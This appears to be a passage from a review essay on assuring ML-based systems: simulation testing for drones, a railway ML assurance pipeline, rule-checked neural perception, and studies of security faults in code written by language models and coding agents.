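The survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* finds little work that traces the requirements on a learned component to those on the whole system. In *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and Burton (2025) traced hazards to the requirements for a highway lane detector, and they describe their study as the first detailed one of its kind. The first two gaps identified in the workshop paper were therefore still research topics a year later, including for Burton.

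### Tests flown in simulation

With W = 2 and a base rate of 0.5, an engineer also needs about 15,000 independent encounters without a miss to be 95% confident of meeting a target of 0.02%. Teams turn to simulators because few can arrange that many real encounters, especially dangerous ones.

At the workshop, Ryan, von Essen, Shackley and McDermid addressed this problem for the learned flight controller of an inspection drone. The "reality gap" in their title is the difference between how a system behaves in a simulator and how it behaves in the world. A separate drone project shows what a safety argument based on simulated tests must cover, although that drone's controller follows written rules. In *Safety assurance challenges for autonomous drones in Underground Mining Environments*, Ryan, Badyal and colleagues (2024) developed a function that returns a drone automatically when it loses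 contact with its pilot in a newly blasted tunnel. The drone can't simply land there, because nobody can safely fetch it and a damaged battery could ignite methane or coal dust.

Ryan and colleagues planned to base much of their safety case on simulation, because extensive test flights in the mine would disrupt work and wear out the drone, and their test space has none of the mine's harsh conditions. The safety case would also draw on a formal model of the control software, simple physical tests and operating procedures. Their first design recorded the pilot's commands and played them back in reverse. In the simulator, the drone at first failed to reverse the commands because of a logical error in the model, which the team corrected. The simulated drone also drifted off course, which strengthened the argument for giving it a way to work out its own position.

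These two findings differ in strength as evidence. The logical error would have occurred in any tunnel, real or simulated, but how far a drone drifts with dust in its rotors depends on the dust. A simulator's figure for that drift is credible only if somebody has compared it with real flights. *Using simulation*, a University of York guidance page on assurance, similarly advises that a simulation must correspond to reality closely enough for its purpose, and that one that tests sensing must match the raw data from the real sensors in detail.

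The comparison matters more for a learned controller. If developers train it in the same simulator that they use for testing, it may rely on a quirk of the simulated air or motors that further simulated flights would not reveal. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2024), in *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection*, moved a learned controller from the simulator to a real drone. Its actions appeared to counteract disturbances correctly, but the drone's attitude control differed from the simulation. The team traced the difference to the flight mode, in which the real drone turned to face each waypoint. Such a mismatch is hard to detect without a real flight, though easy to fix once found. MazraehKhatiri (2026), in a doctoral thesis on testing autonomous robots, still describes the reality gap as a primary obstacle.

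### A pipeline for driverless trains

Even good safety evidence goes out of date when developers retrain the network. *Continuous Development and Safety Assurance Pipeline for ML-Based Systems* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for trains. The pipeline is part of safe.trAIn, a German project on driverless regional trains, in which a learned function has to detect obstacles on the track. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes the process and its results. The process combines the railway industry's existing development standard with a life cycle for data and models, and every phase is supposed to produce evidence for the assurance case.

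| Phase | Work | Evidence or check |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Define the requirements and the conditions in which the train will run | Arguments that the description is complete and consistent |
| Data preparation | Collect, label and split the images | Checks for bias, wrong labels and gaps |
| Training and verification | Train the network and examine it | Training curves, performance analyses, robustness tests |
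| Integration | Put the network into the train's software | Established practice for safety-critical software |
| System testing | Run the function on the target hardware, on test tracks or in "shadow mode", where it observes normal journeys without controlling the train | Response times and results from the field |
| Operation | Monitor safety-relevant values | Signs that conditions or performance have changed |

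An independent assessor must accept the assurance case before the train enters service. Developers then use what the monitors find in the next round of development, which produces new evidence and a revised case. The team implemented the process with Git, a tool for tracking versions of files, so that many of the checks run automatically.

The project listed 22 "AI safety concerns", such as inaccurate labels and lack of robustness, to decide what the case must cover. The engineers break each concern down into goals for the particular train, and then into requirements that a test or a document can satisfy. These requirements often need a threshold, and Zeller and Schnitzer admit that experts may have to set it by judgement, because nobody knows exactly how a given weakness affects the train's safety. Experts must also interpret the three-dimensional histograms that one automated data-quality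 tool produces. This reliance on people probably limits how quickly an operator can update a network, because faster computers do not speed up the work of the experts or the assessor.

For 17 of the 22 concerns, Zeller and Schnitzer name methods that could show sufficient mitigation. They dismiss concept drift, a change in what the network is supposed to recognize, on the ground that people will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. The project could not show that it had dealt with the other four:

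- differences between synthetic and real data
- unreliability in rare cases
- uncertainty in the network and its surroundings
- drift in the incoming data

These concerns also matter most when the train leaves familiar conditions. Handling rare cases requires a reliable OOD detector, and the project had none to present, although Kirchheim, one of the pipeline paper's thirteen authors, has published several OOD detectors.

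The team implemented the pipeline and tried its assurance methods in a case study of limited scope, with an example safety case, but never took the pipeline through the full cycle. The final report of one subproject, *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug (safe.trAIn)*, describes a working cloud platform for evaluating AI models. According to Fraunhofer, partners from the TÜVs, which are German inspection bodies, prepared a "conceptual assessment", and the project contributed to a standard that defines basic terms for AI on railways. Neither the assessment nor the standard amounts to approval to run a train. The project did not apply published methods for monitoring data drift to its own obstacle detector, so the return path from operation to development remains the least tested part of the pipeline.

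### Pairing neural networks with explicit rules

Another response to these difficulties is to require less of the network. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2022) proposed this for perception, drawing on the psychological theory that people have two kinds of thinking. Type 1 is fast and non-conscious, and handles tasks such as recognizing a face. Type 2 is slow and deliberate, and takes over when something is surprising or the stakes are high. *Dual-Process System* (Czarnecki, 2024), an extended abstract with the same title as the workshop paper, applies the idea to the whole chain from sensors to driving plan.

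In Czarnecki's design, the Type I subsystem is a set of jointly trained neural networks that perceive the surroundings, predict how other road users will move, and plan the car's path. The Type II subsystem consists mainly of explicit rules and logical reasoning, for instance about safe distances. It receives the plan, a map of detected objects and the predictions, each with an uncertainty estimate, and checks whether they are plausible, agree with one another and satisfy the safety rules. The networks control the car as long as the plan passes these checks. If the plan breaks a rule or confidence is too low, the Type II subsystem substitutes a fallback plan, such as stopping at the roadside. A basic fallback is always ready, and the subsystem examines a doubtful detection more closely if there is time. Czarnecki does not say when the networks regain control.

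This should make assurance easier because an assessor can read the rules and perhaps prove properties of them, which nobody can do with millions of network parameters. The assurance case could then rest on the rules catching dangerous plans, rather than on the networks never making one. Engineers have long used a similar design called Simplex, in which a simple, trusted controller is ready to take over from a complex one. Czarnecki presents the new pattern as a refinement for networks whose internal data people cannot read directly.

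Those unreadable data are also the design's weak point. Rules about pedestrians need a list of pedestrians, which comes from the Type I networks. If the networks miss someone, a plan to drive on satisfies every rule. As a partial remedy, Czarnecki proposes uncertainty estimates and additional models with some common-sense knowledge. These help when the network is unsure or an additional model notices what is missing, but a confident miss can still go undetected. A check such as c-flow would be a natural addition. Czarnecki also lists the extra complexity as a drawback, and leaves it to future research to make the rules complete enough and keep the two subsystems consistent. The abstract contains no experiments, so the gain in safety is a hypothesis.

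Czarnecki combines networks with explicit knowledge to make a robot safer, whereas Carnevali and Lippi propose the combination as a tool for safety engineering tasks. Their position paper argues that neuro-symbolic AI "could represent the ideal framework" for using AI in this work while keeping it interpretable, trustworthy and accountable. One can imagine a network that estimates from sensor records how likely a pump is to fail, while engineers write down how pump and valve failures would lead to plant failure. An assessor could then question the engineers' logic without having to understand the network.

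The proposal depends on the written knowledge being correct and the network supplying reliable facts. Learned weights, which made Kirchheim and Ortmeier's unreliable rules about faces usable, could help if the written knowledge is wrong, but they would somewhat reduce the interpretability that Carnevali and Lippi hope to preserve.

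## Security faults in software built with language models

A language model can also write software that contains no learned component. An engineer who finds a fault in such software can trace it to a line of code, but someone has to look for the fault, and an attacker may be looking too. In *LLMs in Web Development*, Tóth, Bisztray and Erdődi (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 2,500 small websites in PHP, a language that runs on web servers, and searched them for security faults.

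### 2,500 websites from one template

The team made each prompt by filling a template with one of 171 tasks, one of 53 kinds of product and one of 100 styles, all chosen at random. A prompt might ask for a comment section for a furniture website in a retro style. The template asked for "sample" code in a single file, complete and ready to deploy, and did not mention security. GPT-4's first attempts left out parts of the database, so the team had the cheaper GPT-3.5 write a second file that set up the database and filled it with example entries. They ran each site in an isolated environment and either corrected errors by hand or excluded the site.

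They looked for three kinds of fault:

- **SQL injection:** the site mixes a visitor's input into a database command, so that the database may carry out part of the input as an instruction.
- **Cross-site scripting (XSS):** the site puts a visitor's input into a page without making it harmless, so that a browser may run it as code.
- **Insecure file upload:** the site accepts files without checking their type, so that a visitor who should only be able to send a picture can send a program.

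Cross-site scripting (XSS) is "stored" if the site saves malicious input and shows it to later visitors, and "reflected" if the site only returns it in its reply to the same request. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) rates SQL injection and insecure upload as high severity and XSS as medium.

Dynamic scanning tests a running site. The team used Burp Suite, a commercial scanner that sends test inputs and inspects the replies, to look for SQL injection and XSS. Such a scanner can show that a fault is real, but it misses faults that leave no trace in the replies. Static analysis reads the code without running it. It can find a missing defence on a page that shows the visitor nothing, but it often doesn't show whether anybody could exploit the gap. The team's scripts searched for checks on uploaded files and for prepared statements, a standard defence against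 SQL injection that keeps a visitor's input separate from the database command. A person can combine both kinds of evidence by reading the code and trying out the site, but doing this for 2,500 sites would be impractical, so the team did it for samples of 50.

| Check | Sites examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic scan | 2,500 | SQL injection on 175 sites, stored XSS on 36, reflected XSS on 202 |
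| Static check of uploads | 482 with an upload function | 376 without a file-type check (78%) |
| Static check for prepared statements | 2,293 that use database commands | 1,150 without them (50%) |
| Manual audit of random sites | 50 | 19 with vulnerable parameters (38%) |
| Manual test of sites that had passed the scans | 50 | 4 with missed faults, about 33 too simple to test properly |

A vulnerable parameter is an input, such as a form field, through which an attacker might reach a fault.

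### What the counts support

The positive findings were mostly right. The team checked 50 cases for each type of fault, counting the two forms of XSS separately, and found two false alarms, both for SQL injection. A clean scan is harder to interpret. The 33 simple sites lacked features such as user input or a page that displayed a result, so a scanner or a person had little to test. The other 17 sites had something to test, and the scans had missed a fault in 4 of them. That is nearly a quarter, which is a rough figure from so few sites but a good reason not to treat the unflagged sites as safe. Static tools can also miss a great deal. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a static tool found the targeted weakness in 18% of programs by the coding assistant Copilot, while people found it in 74%.

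Tóth and colleagues report that 26% of the sites had at least one fault exploitable through the web, but they don't show the calculation. The dynamic scan flagged 279 sites (11.16%), and adding the 376 sites with unsafe uploads gives 655, or 26.2%. If they calculated it this way, they counted any site with both problems twice. Such overlap is likely, since the scan's three site counts total 413 although it flagged only 279 different sites. If every flagged site also had an unsafe upload, the share would be only 15%. Faults that the scans missed would raise it.

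Other figures also disagree, though the differences hardly matter. The abstract gives 11.56% for the dynamic scan and the results give 11.16%, a difference of ten sites. The results also mention 901 vulnerable parameters, but the listed counts (459 for SQL injection, 57 for stored XSS and 394 for reflected XSS) add up to 910, so somebody probably swapped two digits.

The total of 2,440 "confirmed" vulnerable parameters is a bigger problem. The paper doesn't explain this total, but it equals 910 + 376 + 1,150 + 4, where the 1,150 would be the sites without prepared statements and the 4 would be the faults from the manual test. If so, nearly half of the total is missing defences that nobody had shown to be exploitable. The manual audit's 38% also includes such cases, so it measures something broader than the 26%. The audit covered only 50 sites, so the 95% confidence interval for its figure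 runs from about 26% to 52%.

The result for uploads is the most reliable, because it has a clear denominator and all 50 cases the team checked by hand were real.

These rates are limited evidence about GPT-4 in general because they depend on the wording of the prompt. Programmers who request sample code usually want a short illustration, and illustrations often leave out defences. But the prompt also specified code that was ready to deploy, and the single-file rule left little room for a realistic design. The rates therefore estimate what would happen if somebody put such a sample online unchanged. A request for production code might have produced more defences, but also more forms and uploads to defend, so it is hard to say whether the rates would have been higher or lower.

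The study supports a warning against deploying this code without review, but it can't show that GPT-4 was worse than a human programmer, because it has no human-written websites for the same prompts. Security benchmarks typically lack a matched human baseline, according to *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026). Other studies that compare AI-written and human-written code have mixed results. Morkonda and colleagues summarize three earlier comparisons. Perry and colleagues found that developers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code, Sandoval and colleagues found no significant difference on low-level tasks in C, and Asare and colleagues found that language models did about as well as people. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports more high-severity faults in AI-written code.

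### What has changed since GPT-4

The PHP results describe one model from early 2024. Later measurements use other tasks and mostly other languages, so their rates cannot be compared directly with the 26%, but they show how newer models compare with older ones on the same tasks.

Santos de Moura and colleagues tested three generations of models from each of seven families. They had every model attempt the same 119 small programming tasks 100 times, then ran functional tests and a security test on each program. For OpenAI's main models, the share of programs that worked but were insecure fell from 30% with GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026. All of this improvement came with GPT-5 in 2025, which had a share of about 10%. GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs no longer failed any of the cross-site scripting (XSS) tests.

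Other developers' models improved less evenly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still wrote working but insecure code 28% of the time, because its ability to produce working code had grown about as fast as its ability to produce secure code. Alibaba's Qwen models did not improve on XSS. Almost every model in the study wrote visitors' input into log files without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge entries. The tasks include no PHP. They are also older than most of the models, so they may have appeared in some models' training data, which could make the improvement look larger than it is.

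*Specification Before Generation* (2026) reports that Veracode, a company that sells security testing, tested more than a hundred models over four years. 44% of the generated code failed, almost the same share as at the start. An average across all the models can hide gains among the best ones, and Veracode also used different tests.

Researchers now also test coding agents, which use a language model to read and write files and run the code it writes. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turns 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks, from filling in a function to rebuilding a large part of a project. The instructions describe what the software should do but don't mention security. Six agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and was secure on only 25.1%. Of the seven programming languages,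 PHP had the lowest rate of working and secure code, 10.4% across the six agents, although Wu and colleagues attribute much of the difference between languages to the types of fault in each language's tasks.

They also favoured difficult cases when choosing tasks, so 25.1% is not an estimate for everyday websites. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working but insecure code in 13% of attempts on the small tasks and about 64% on these, so a single percentage for the security of AI-written code means little without a description of the tasks.

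The agents did best on memory errors, producing working, secure code on 34% of those tasks. The defence against these errors is a local check that careful programmers write anyway. On tasks where the software had to withhold private data, the rate was below 1%. The instructions did not specify which data were private, so an agent had to work out how people might misuse the finished software. A programmer given the same instructions might also miss some of these misuses, but the benchmark has no human results for comparison.

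The PHP prompts did not ask for security, a choice Tóth and colleagues defended partly by citing evidence that language models often failed to fix faults even when asked. Newer agents more often produced code that was both working and secure when Wu and colleagues added one sentence requesting secure code. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, two other agents gained about 16 and 17 percentage points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. All four still failed on most tasks.

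Existing code also affects what an agent writes. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that new server code was less secure when the surrounding files were insecure, and more secure when they were secure. Santos de Moura and colleagues saw a similar effect on a smaller scale. When the prompt had already imported an unsafe way of reading a file format, the models mostly used it. A company with old, faulty code may therefore get more faulty code from an agent, and could improve the results by supplying safe functions for it to call.

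The workshop's other security paper, by Addad and Kapusta, also concerns supplied material. It deals with systems that look up stored documents before they answer. These systems depend on the integrity of those documents, as Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) also stress in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*.

### Whether repair and verification help

In *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code*, Cheng (2026) tested whether a language model could find and repair faults in its own code. The code was a course-management website that ChatGPT had written in PHP, JavaScript and Python. In each of up to four rounds, a model looked for faults and changed the code, and Cheng then ran functional tests and simulated attacks.

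| Task for the model | Result in PHP |
|---|---|
| Repair one known fault in a few files | All 7 cases secure and working after one round |
| Find and repair faults in one of five stages of the site | 2 stages secure and working after one round, 1 after four rounds, 2 never |
| Find and repair faults in the whole site | Never both secure and working |

On the whole PHP site, the attacks stopped succeeding in the second round, but the site failed its functional tests in every round. A broken page can resist an attack because it no longer does anything, so a repair loop needs both kinds of test. The JavaScript site passed both after one round and the Python site after three. These results don't show that PHP is harder to repair, because there was only one site per language. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because for the small repairs Cheng identified the fault for the model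 and supplied a test that demonstrated it. Outside an experiment, someone would have to find the fault first.

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a gain for its own method, SecGent. On 48 tasks with five attempts each, the agent Claude Code wrote code that both worked and was secure 86.7% of the time. A general request for security raised this only to 87.9%, because more programs were secure but fewer worked. SecGent reached 93.3%, about 13 more successes in 240 attempts than with the general request.

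Some of the benefit of such methods may come simply from making more calls to the model. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, compared several of them with a baseline that made the same number of calls. The baseline generated several answers, and a ranking program that relied mainly on a static code analyzer chose one. On measures that the ranking program did not optimize, the baseline matched or beat self-correction and a separate reviewing agent in at least 13 of 16 comparisons. In a wider test of 66 techniques on one model, only one clearly beat the baseline on its main goal, about as many as would be expected by chance.

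Generating several answers can produce a secure one when a single attempt does not. Wu and colleagues tested six agents and found that 44% of the tasks were solved securely by at least one of them, compared with 25.1% for the best agent alone. But they knew which answers were secure because they had written a hidden attack test for each task. A developer with six working versions of a new website has no such test and needs another way to tell which version is safe.
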